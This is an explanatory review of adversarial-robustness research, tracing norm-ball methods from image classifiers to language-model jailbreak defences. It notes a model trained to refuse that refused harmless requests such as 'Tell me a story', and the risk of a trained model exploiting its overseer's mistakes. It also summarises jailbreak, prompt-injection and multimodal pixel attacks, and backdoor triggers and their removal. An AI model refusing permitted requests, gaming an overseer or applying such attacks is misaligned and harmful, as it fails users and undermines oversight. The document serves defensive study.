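Failure is also little help in choosing between ordinary networks, because they all fail. Suppose an engineer thinks half of the available networks have learned sound concepts. If every network scores zero, the engineer should still think so after the test. Defenders of the test can answer that no network has learned sound concepts yet, which would also explain why they all fail. Settling this would require a network known to be sound on other grounds, and nobody can certify one. A high score is more informative than a low one because few networks achieve it.

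The failure justifies some distrust of confidence scores. If someone can alter an image of static until a network is 90% confident that it shows a cat, the network's confidence score means little for deliberately altered inputs. This distrust doesn't extend to static from a broken camera, because Salvatore's group had to search for noise images that produced the effect.

Failing the test also gives a reason to doubt that a network will treat two pictures alike when they look alike to a person. This matters in ordinary use whenever a camera, file format or processing step changes. Ford and colleagues found an example that involved no attacker. They tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures, and it correctly classified 57% of images with severe added noise. It got 10% right on the benchmark's published versions, which differ only by JPEG compression that people can barely see. Its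 label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%. An attack on the norm ball would not have shown which processing step would cause the errors, and the group found out only by running the network on both versions.

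## Does norm-ball robustness carry over to other image failures?

The network that misclassified a space shuttle as a submarine after JPEG compression had been trained on random noise. The fourth claim for the norm ball, that solving it helps with harder problems, suggests that adversarial training might prevent such failures. The claim could be true in two ways, which need separate evidence. The trained networks might also resist rotations, fog or a change of camera. Or only the methods might carry over, in which case an engineer would train a new network with the usual recipe, replacing the ball with a set of rotations or weather effects.

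### From one set of changes to another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained the network design from Mądry's team on CIFAR-10 against one kind of change at a time, then attacked it with others. The L∞ radius was 4/255, half the usual one. The L1 radius was about 7.8, enough to move seven colour values from minimum to maximum. A third adversary could rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly. A dash marks a combination the paper's table omits.

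| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | – | 82.5 |
| L∞ and L1 | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | – |
| L∞ and rotation | 93.1 | 69.6 | – | 75.2 |

Training against L∞ perturbations, the most common choice, gave almost no robustness to rotations and little to L1 perturbations. This is partly because the largest L1 ball that fits inside the L∞ ball has a radius of 4/255, one five-hundredth of the L1 adversary's budget. Robustness in one ball therefore implies very little about robustness in the other.

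But geometry can't explain why the L1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under the L∞ attack. The largest L∞ ball inside its training ball has a radius of only about 0.65/255, less than a sixth of the attack's radius, so the network did learn some robustness that extends beyond its training ball. Croce and Hein write that L∞-trained networks are no more robust than ordinary ones to small changes in other norms. That is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where L∞ training raised accuracy under L1 attack from zero to 16.4%. It is about right for handwritten digits, where the L∞-trained network scored 12.1% under L1 attack and the ordinary one 12.4%.

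The digit network failed because its defense works only against L∞ attacks. Most pixels in a digit picture are black, and the network's first layer learned to filter out any pixel value below the L∞ limit of 0.3. An L∞ adversary cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold, but an L1 or L2 adversary can by concentrating the whole perturbation on a few pixels.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. Their dataset is the earlier example with one strong feature, which matches the label nine times in ten, and 10,000 weak ones. The L∞ adversary may again move every number by 0.06, and the L1 adversary may make changes that add up to 2. A short argument shows the clash:

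1. The L∞ adversary takes an input from the first class and shifts its weak features until they look like the second class. The strong feature is still +1 nine times in ten.
2. The L1 adversary takes an input from the second class and flips its strong feature, which uses exactly the whole budget of 2. The strong feature is now +1 nine times in ten, and the weak features still look like the second class.
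3. The altered inputs from both classes now follow the same distribution. If a classifier answers "first class" on some share of them, it is right on that share of the first group and wrong on the same share of the second.
4. The same holds with the classes exchanged. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, an average of 50%, which it could also get by always giving the same answer.

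Different kinds of robustness interfere much less on photographs. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on whichever of the L∞ and L1 changes did more damage to each picture, it classified 61.1% of test pictures correctly under both attacks. Without interference, a single network could at best match the weaker of the two networks trained on only one kind of change, which scored 66.2%. For L∞ and rotation, the figures were 65.7% and 71.0%. Accuracy fell about five points short of this limit in both cases, and the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

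A network trained against each set of perturbations can still be vulnerable to an attack that combines them. An attack that used part of its budget to rotate the image and the rest to add L∞ noise reduced the last network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

### Attacks that nobody trained on

An engineer can train against several known attacks, but some attacks will be new. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against 32 attacks of five types: L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping, which bends the image smoothly, and changes to the values stored in a JPEG file. Training hard against warping made networks less robust to all the other types. Compared with L∞ training, L2 training protected slightly less against L∞ attacks and more against all the others.

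Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this into a benchmark by adding adversarial fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. For each attack, a network's score is its accuracy over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means that a network matches this best accuracy without having trained against the attack. The overall score is the average over six attacks not used in training.

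An undefended network scored 14.0. L∞ training at a radius of only 1/255 raised the score to 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. At 4/255, the score was 42.3 and the loss of clean accuracy was 2.8 points. Robustness therefore transferred with little loss of clean accuracy, and defenders of the norm ball could emphasize this more than they do.

Increasing the L∞ training radius further, from 4/255 to 16/255, raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks to 37.5. Someone who looked only at L∞ results would have chosen the network that did worse against unforeseen attacks. L2 training scored 50.7 against unforeseen attacks, improving on all of them except fog. Training on both norms together took twice the computation and scored 50.9.

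*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019), a later and much enlarged version of the same paper, switched to the full ImageNet collection and a new set of eight attacks. Some overlay the picture with wood grain or coloured polygons, and others pixelate it or shift its colour channels. The unforeseen score is now the average accuracy under these attacks, so it isn't comparable with the earlier one.

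| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ at 4/255 | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, radius 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, transformer | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | ordinary, with extra data | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
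| DINOv2 ViT-large | self-supervised | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

On the ResNet-50, norm-ball training raised the score six- to ninefold, but the score started near zero and remained very low. The training also lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points. Most of the gain came from a few attacks. L∞ training raised accuracy under the wood-grain attack from 6.3% to 23.9% and under snow from 0.1% to 15.6%. Under the polygons and Gabor noise, accuracy stayed below 1.5%.

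DINOv2, in the last row, has the best score in the table, though it was trained on a large collection of unlabeled photographs without adversarial training. An ordinary ConvNeXt with no measurable L∞ robustness also beats both robust ResNets. These networks differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, and within one architecture it clearly helped. But a laboratory that wants robustness to unfamiliar image changes might gain more from better general training than from norm-ball training, and would keep its clean accuracy.

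Kang and colleagues had already seen a smaller version of this effect. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes random alterations into the training pictures, scored 23.2 on their benchmark, against 13.2 without it, and its clean accuracy rose slightly. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score by less, from 13.4 to 19.0. Norm-ball adversarial training still did much better in that test, with scores of 42.3 and 50.7. The two benchmarks give different results because the later one includes much stronger ordinary networks and harsher attacks.

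### Blur, fog and new photographs

Most image failures in practice involve no attacker. Researchers usually test for these failures with common corruptions, which are randomly generated blur, noise, weather effects and compression at several strengths. Random corruptions are much milder than adversarial ones. In the experiments by Kang's group, random fog, snow and Gabor noise had little effect on classifiers that the optimised versions fooled with high confidence. A network could therefore resist common corruptions much better than its scores in the last table suggest.

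Norm-ball training helps with some corruptions and harms performance on others. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper linked adversarial examples to errors in noise, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but lowered it on pictures with fog or reduced contrast. This is probably because adversarially trained networks learn to ignore fine detail and rely on broad differences in brightness, which noise preserves and fog reduces. This would also explain why L2 training didn't help against adversarial fog.

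Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2021 that Lp adversarial training is a strong baseline against common corruptions if the radius is chosen for that purpose. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether it helped at all. Together with the benchmark results of Kang's group, this suggests that the standard leaderboard radii are too large for anyone mainly concerned with ordinary image damage. Adversarial training with a small radius seems to help and sacrifices little other performance, while the larger radii that win leaderboards improve norm-ball accuracy but make other things worse.

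A network that resists L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 test images may lose that resistance on photographs from another source. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 706 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 23 shifts in the data and 6 kinds of attack that the networks had not trained on. Robustness on the standard test predicted robustness after a shift almost perfectly, along a straight line. From such lines, the team predicted that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness under shift.

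The line implies that the leaderboard's ranking of networks tends to carry over to shifted data, but that their robust accuracy can fall sharply. Suppose that, under some shift, networks keep half of their standard robust accuracy. The 2024 CIFAR-10 record holder, at 73.71%, would then score about 37%, and even a network with a perfect standard score would reach only 50%.

Li's result seems to contradict the benchmark of Kang's group, where more L∞ robustness eventually meant less robustness to other attacks, but the two made different comparisons. Kang's group took one architecture and increased only the training radius. The 706 networks differ in architecture, data and training method, and whatever makes a network better overall can raise both scores. The resulting correlation doesn't guarantee that every way of raising one score will also raise the other. In Li's own experiments, extra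 data, data augmentation, better architectures and some kinds of regularization improved robustness under shift. Several of these had also raised the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records.

### Robust networks as a starting point

Transfer learning from ImageNet helps developers with tasks that have few pictures, such as telling bird species apart. The network with the best ImageNet accuracy is normally the best starting point. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were often more accurate on the new tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

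This is probably the most surprising of the side benefits that Mangal and colleagues list. The gain is in accuracy on unattacked pictures, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone attacks the network. It also gives some support to the idea that training a network not to rely on invisible patterns forces it to learn more widely useful features. But it doesn't show that the adapted network is robust to anything, and the comparison was with ordinary networks of the same design from 2020. A developer today could start from something like DINOv2 instead, and we can't infer from the advantage over an ordinary ResNet how a robust network would compare with that.

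### Keeping the recipe and changing the set

Networks trained for norm-ball robustness are only partly robust to other image failures, but the training method has carried over better. In the best example, from the table at the start of this section, Tramèr and Boneh replaced the L∞ ball with rotations and shifts and ran the usual adversarial training. The resulting network kept 82.5% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary network. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a smaller loss than any L∞ robustness has required on CIFAR-10. The same network had 0% accuracy under L∞ attack.

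Rotations are also easier to test, because the set has only three parameters, the angle and the two shifts. Combining the 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels either way with an angle every two degrees from −30 to 30 gives 1,519 images to try. This search uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead the tester.

A proof has to cover the angles between grid points, and norm balls can do this. When a computer rotates a picture, it fills in each pixel by blending neighbouring pixels. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the corner pixels lie about 22 pixels from the centre, and a rotation of 0.005 degrees moves them by about 0.002 of a pixel. Even where black borders on white, no colour value changes by more than about 0.7 on the 0–255 scale. Every picture within 0.005 degrees of a chosen angle therefore lies in an L∞ ball of radius 0.7/255 around the picture at that angle. About 2,000 such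 balls, one for every hundredth of a degree, cover all rotations of up to ten degrees either way. A certifier that proves the label holds in each ball has proved that it holds for the whole interval.

In 2021, Linyi Li, Weber and colleagues used a related combination of sampled angles and randomized smoothing to certify 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This is modest for a change that people hardly notice, but no pixel-space ball of a usable size would contain such rotations. The norm ball is a component of the proof, so here it does serve as the "bedrock" that Mangal's group calls it.

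The same trick works for changes that a programmer can simulate. Kaufmann and colleagues define each of their attacks by a function A that takes a picture x and a list of hidden numbers δ, such as the brightness of every snowflake. The permitted pictures are

{ A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε }

The norm ball now limits changes to the snowflakes, and the attacker runs projected gradient descent on δ exactly as before. Nineteen attacks in their code library work this way. With heavy snow or pixelation, however, the original label may no longer fit the altered picture, so the team had to run a study with people to check that the pictures were still recognisable.

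Some changes, such as the way a scene looks under different lamps, are hard to simulate but easy to photograph. Wong and Kolter proposed in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) that a generative model should learn such a set from examples:

1. Collect pairs of pictures that show the same thing under different conditions.
2. Train an encoder that sums up the difference within each pair as a short list of numbers z, together with a generator g that rebuilds the second picture from the first picture and z.
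3. Choose a radius ε large enough that the lists for most real pairs fall inside the ball ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε.
4. Train the classifier on the worst picture that the generator can produce from that ball, which means making this quantity small:

E [ max over ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, g(x, z), y) ]

Only the generator g is new in this formula. Randomized smoothing carries over too, because noise can be added to z instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter trained classifiers with measured and certified robustness to learned image corruptions and lighting changes, and report that accuracy on unaltered images also improved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also trains classifiers on learned models of natural variation, and tests whether a model learned on one dataset can be reused on another. A separate chapter extends verification tools to S-shaped activation functions, which ReLU-based tools do not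 handle exactly, and tests them on images of digits and CIFAR-10.

A proof of this kind covers every picture the generator can make from the ball, but no others. If real fog looks different from the fog in the training pairs, the certificate does not cover it. The generator may also remove the object from a picture, and the classifier is then trained to give the wrong label. A learned set avoids the problem that Mangal's group saw in similarity networks, since it does not require judging similarity at test time, but developers must trust the generator instead. They can check how closely it reproduces pairs left out of its training, but this measures average quality, so the worst-case guarantee depends on a test of the average case.

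These results are much stronger evidence that norm-ball methods transfer to other image failures than that models trained on norm balls do. Attacks, training and, to a lesser degree, proofs have all worked on sets that look nothing like an Lp ball in pixel space, but only after someone has specified the set or collected examples of it. An engineer can do neither for an attack that nobody has thought of. The only protection against such an attack is whatever robustness carries over from the network's existing training, and in benchmarks this is well below the protection from training on the attack directly.

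In *Position Paper: Beyond Robustness Against Single Attack Types* (2024), Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore urge researchers to stop concentrating on one norm at a time and to work on resistance to several attacks at once and to unforeseen attacks. They also define a third problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which new attacks appear after deployment and the defender has to update the network quickly each time. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that such updates are feasible for a few known sets but would lower accuracy by several points. The network also stays vulnerable to each new attack until it is updated.

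## Did the methods carry over to language models?

Norm-ball methods carried over to other image changes once someone had specified the set of permitted changes. Specifying that set is much harder for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway, and as with an image classifier, a single input is enough to show a failure.

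### A problem without a ball

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move to language models has made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the co-authors, had spent years breaking image defences.

Researchers dropped the norm ball for language models because the task is different. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has not fooled an image classifier, because the correct label has changed too. The ball was used to keep the label fixed. A rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" applies to every input, so attackers need not stay close to a particular starting text. They may write anything, at any length and over several turns. Some studies even let them retrain the model, which would be pointless with an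 image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

In one respect this is what Goodfellow wanted when he said he would rather test every possible input if he could label them all. But the hard part is now judging the output rather than specifying the input, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's reply for set phrases. Later ones used a second language model to judge it, and Rando's group lists several problems with this. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. An attack can cause errors in the judge as well as the model. A defence that uses the same judge to block bad replies automatically gets a perfect score. A model that refuses everything also looks perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, and they have no agreed test for it.

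FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, had raised a related worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making advanced AI safe use one model, the overseer, to train or check another. Training that rewards a model for high scores from the overseer also rewards it for exploiting the overseer's mistakes, so an overseer that is right on average may not be good enough.

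Attacks on language models are also harder to automate. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly and follow the gradient, but can only swap one token for another. According to Rando's group, people still found better attacks on language models than programs did. Both of the main norm-ball methods therefore lack something they need. Adversarial training needs a program that finds strong attacks quickly, and a certificate needs a formal statement of what to prove.

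A defender of the norm ball can point out that it provided everything missing here, including the clear test of success that let audits of image defences settle disputes. Rando's group recommends that researchers seeking scientific understanding study formal sub-problems similar to the norm ball. A critic can answer that the methods worked only under conditions that language models don't offer, so even a complete solution for images might have been of little use for language models, and that progress was slow even under those conditions. Both may be right, since the defender's argument is about measurement and the critic's is about transfer.

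The group also makes a stronger claim, that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, they have "little hope" with the broader ones. This would follow if language models posed the same problem with extra difficulties, but their problem may be easier in some ways. An image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never call a cat guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and his co-authors acknowledge this view but reply that a model can reveal dangerous knowledge in many forms, including answers to a series of innocent questions. Schwinn and colleagues note that developers can put separate filters on a language model's inputs and outputs, and that such filters have worked well in tests. An image classifier outputs only a label, so an output filter would have very little to examine.

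### Moving the ball inside the model

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before it does anything else with it. Tokens are discrete, but an embedding can change by any small amount, so the norm ball and projected gradient descent can be used again. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a training method on this. One step goes as follows:

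1. Take a harmful request and pair it with a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Put an L2 ball around the embedding of each token in the request. The radius ε is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding.
3. Take ten gradient steps inside the balls to make the harmful answer as likely as possible.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that, with these altered embeddings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
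5. Train on ordinary questions with useful answers as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

If x is the request, E(x) its embeddings and δ the change found in step 3, steps 4 and 5 make this quantity small:

− log P(refusal | E(x) + δ) + log P(harmful answer | E(x) + δ) − log P(useful answer | ordinary question)

This is adversarial training as Mądry's team formulated it, except that the adversary pulls the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas the image adversary pushes it away from the right one. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so the method nearly switches the term off once it is below a chosen value. A second version leaves out the ordinary questions and instead penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

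The embedding method needs 20 passes through the network to make one adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains against real text attacks. Over a whole training run, the embedding method used at least 299 times less computation.

The containment argument doesn't apply here. Two embeddings of average length are within 10% of that length of each other only if their cosine similarity is above 0.995, so the balls contain hardly any real text except the original request. Real attackers can only type text, so they can't reach the other points. Their attacks also add whole sentences, which puts them far outside the balls. Any protection against text attacks therefore has to come from transfer, which was weak between L∞ changes and rotations of images.

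The transfer was substantial in this case. Xhonneux's team trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with three kinds of text attack. One attack, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of test requests against the R2D2 model and on 10% against the same kind of model trained with embedding attacks. Phi-3-mini, trained with the second version of the method, resisted every attack in the main test. Fine-tuning another model the same way but without the embedding attack did not improve robustness, so the gains came from the attack.

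However, the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and a model that resists all 40 could still fail on up to about 7% of such requests (at 95% confidence). The rewriting attack also often succeeded against two of the models trained with the first version. The team reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under a text attack, and suggests that the embedding attack can be used in place of the text attack, which takes more computation. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four data points, and all the models compared were versions of Gemma.

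In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), Fu and Wang tried to explain the transfer by studying linear transformers, much simplified language models that learn to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. They proved an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the radius of the embedding ball grows. This supports the idea that training inside the ball can help against attacks outside it, but predicting numbers is very different from refusing dangerous requests.

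### What the training costs

A larger radius made the models in Xhonneux's experiments more robust and less useful. Seven versions of Gemma ranged from robust but useless to less robust but slightly more useful than the original. This trade-off resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, but usefulness is harder to measure.

Benchmarks usually test general knowledge without the formatting that marks turns in a conversation, but test safety with it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat and still score well on knowledge. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?". It had apparently learned to refuse commands because most of its training requests were phrased that way. Rephrasing could also get harmful requests answered. The models trained on embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests, but the team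 noticed that they were also sensitive to style.

### From embeddings to hidden layers

An adversary can also alter the numbers that a model computes in its later layers, where they represent more abstract features of the text. Researchers call training against such changes latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues proposed it for language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* because ordinary adversarial training works poorly against failures unlike the attacks used in training. Their adversary aimed only to make the model perform badly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used an adversary that aimed for a specific harmful answer. It could alter four layers spaced evenly through the network, each with its own L2 limit.

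The table gives their results for Llama3-8B as percentages. The last column is for refusal training combined with attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Plain harmful request succeeds | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
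| Rewriting by another model succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the start of the answer succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Automated search for token strings succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to rewriting, but adversarial training on hidden layers and embeddings did not. The combined method lowered the general knowledge score by 2.5 points. On an older model, Llama2-7B, it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2 and matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

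A judge based on GPT-4o produced these attack rates, and the team estimated by hand that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful were false alarms. Researchers testing image classifiers with a norm ball never had to correct for this kind of error. The true rates may therefore be lower than those in the table, at least for the attacks the team ran. But the team also found ways around the trained model's refusals by hand, so the low rates don't guarantee that the model would resist a patient person.

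Sheshadri's group also tested backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors and tried to remove the harmful behaviour without using the triggers. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, mostly failed. For one model, a separate scoring model rated the answers to triggered prompts at −6.95 before training, −1.27 after preference training and +2.78 when the team added latent attacks. Adding the attacks hardly changed the scores without the trigger, which were 4.13 after preference training alone and 3.92 with the attacks. Latent attacks probably help because a trigger works by changing the model's hidden activations, and an adversary who can change those directly may reach a similar state without knowing the trigger.

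In this experiment, the norm ball served as a proxy for inputs that nobody could list, as early researchers had hoped it would for images. But the team knew roughly what kind of harm to look for, and it experimented only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The method was less successful against an attacker who can retrain the model. Sheshadri's group used several techniques to make models forget dangerous biology and hacking knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of that knowledge. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance when the techniques didn't include latent attacks and 60% when they did.

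### Later checks and variants

Later findings on these methods are mixed. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), which offers a rival method, cites a 2024 study for its claim that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. A severe reduction is hard to reconcile with the small losses in the table, although Sheshadri and colleagues admit that the results depend heavily on the choice of layers, data and radius.

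*SecPO* (2026) includes a more direct test, on prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model reads. It compared training Llama-3.1-8B on fixed text attacks with training it on attacks optimised in embedding space. The attack success rate was 1.8% after training on the fixed texts and between 2.2% and 7.0% after the six versions of embedding-space training. The embedding attacks used ten extra slots in the prompt instead of small changes to existing tokens, so this isn't quite the norm-ball method. Still, the result suggests that a continuous attack that takes little compute may add nothing when a developer already has good examples of real attacks.

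Other researchers have been extending the method. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Birrell and colleagues put a second ball around the training data. If P is the usual distribution of training examples, the adversary may replace it with any distribution Q within a distance ρ, measured by a statistical divergence D:

max over D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E [ loss under the embedding attack ], with examples drawn from Q

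The inner attack still changes the embeddings. The outer one gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst, whereas ordinary adversarial risk weights all examples equally.

Randomized smoothing has also inspired SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers both this defence and norm-ball training for images. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each and combines the model's responses. As with noisy copies of an image, the hope is that random changes will disrupt a carefully optimised attack. But the image certificate covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't carry over to jailbreaks in which the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt.

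### Pictures in the prompt

Many language models now accept pictures too, so attacks can again be confined to a norm ball around a picture's pixels. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared attacks through text and pictures in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* One text attack made LLaMA, a model with no safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in 61% of cases, but it worked in only 8% on Vicuna, a version trained to avoid such output.

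To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attack was weak, the team built tests with known answers on GPT-2, a smaller model. They searched by brute force for short prompts that led to a very unlikely next word, then ran the attacks to see if they could find any prompt that did the same. The better of two attacks solved 11.1% of the tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. This attack would therefore often have failed on Vicuna even if the safety training had been useless.

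The team then attacked models that accept images by running ordinary projected gradient descent on the pixels, starting from random noise. The attack succeeded every time against all four models tested. The average change for each model had an L2 length between 0.86 and 3.91. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the largest average, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, would be less than three colour steps per value. The paper calls LLaVA, the weakest model, ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by these distances it is three to five times more vulnerable.

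Continuous attacks on images had shown that some embeddings led to harmful output, a weakness that the discrete text attacks of the time missed. Carlini's team therefore conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too. Within a year, as Xhonneux and colleagues note, attacks adapted to each model succeeded nearly 100% of the time on widely used language models.

The pixel ball matters less here than it does for classifiers, because a malicious user can upload any picture, including pure static. The ball is more relevant when an outsider alters an ordinary-looking picture that an honest user then passes to an assistant. The outsider has a reason to keep the changes hard to see, although they could also choose a different innocent picture.

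Robust image encoders offer a defence against such an outsider. Many of these models use CLIP to turn the picture into numbers for the language model, often without changing CLIP's weights. In 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues, a group that included Croce and Hein, adversarially trained CLIP's encoder in *Robust CLIP*. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the training makes this quantity small:

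E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

The new encoder then gives nearly the same output for every picture in the ball as the old encoder gave for the unmodified picture, so developers can swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the language part. This is the most direct reuse of norm-ball training in language models, since both the set and the method are unchanged.

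### Smaller problems on purpose

Schwinn and colleagues called for simpler objectives at almost the same time as Rando's group published its paper. One way to get clean measurements back, they suggest, is to test narrow behaviours, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs. A program can detect slurs far more easily than it can judge whether a reply is dangerous. Carlini's team had used a similar check, based on a word list, in 2023 and found fewer than ten misleading cases in the replies they inspected, including one in which the model swore and then said it was joking.

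Another suggestion is to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers then know that a successful attack exists, so an attack that fails must be too weak. Otherwise they can learn little from failure alone, because automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits. The secret phrase restores something like the old check that an unlimited attack on an image classifier must succeed.

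Schwinn's group also wants shared leaderboards and more work on open models, whose weights outsiders can examine. Companies change their own models without notice, so when an attack stops working, the reason may be a better model or just a new filter. The group doubts that outside audits will correct the field as often as they did for images, because attacking language models costs much more than attacking image models.

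Language models already had a similar leaderboard, JailbreakBench, which Robey's dissertation describes. It tests models on 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and several people who had built RobustBench, including Croce and Andriushchenko, worked on it. RobustBench needed only the correct label of each picture, but the builders of JailbreakBench also had to choose a judge to decide whether a reply counted as a jailbreak. They compared six candidates with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies.

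Schwinn and colleagues list objections to their own advice to study small problems. Defences that did well inside the norm ball failed against colour changes and weather effects, and researchers might learn equally little about blocking dangerous chemistry from a defence against slurs. People working on the real problem discovered that simple rewording, which automated attacks had missed, could defeat many safeguards. Models also improve so quickly that a solution to a small problem may be obsolete before anyone can apply it. The researchers' best reply is that they want small problems studied alongside realistic ones, and they promised to review their position after a year or more.

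Some work from 2026 fits the earlier advice to study simpler, better-defined problems, though its researchers may not have been following it. Fu and Wang chose a problem simple enough for a proof. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for latent adversarial training, but tests it on classifiers built from language models, where each input has a correct label. It leaves open-ended text, where jailbreaks are hard to define, for later work.
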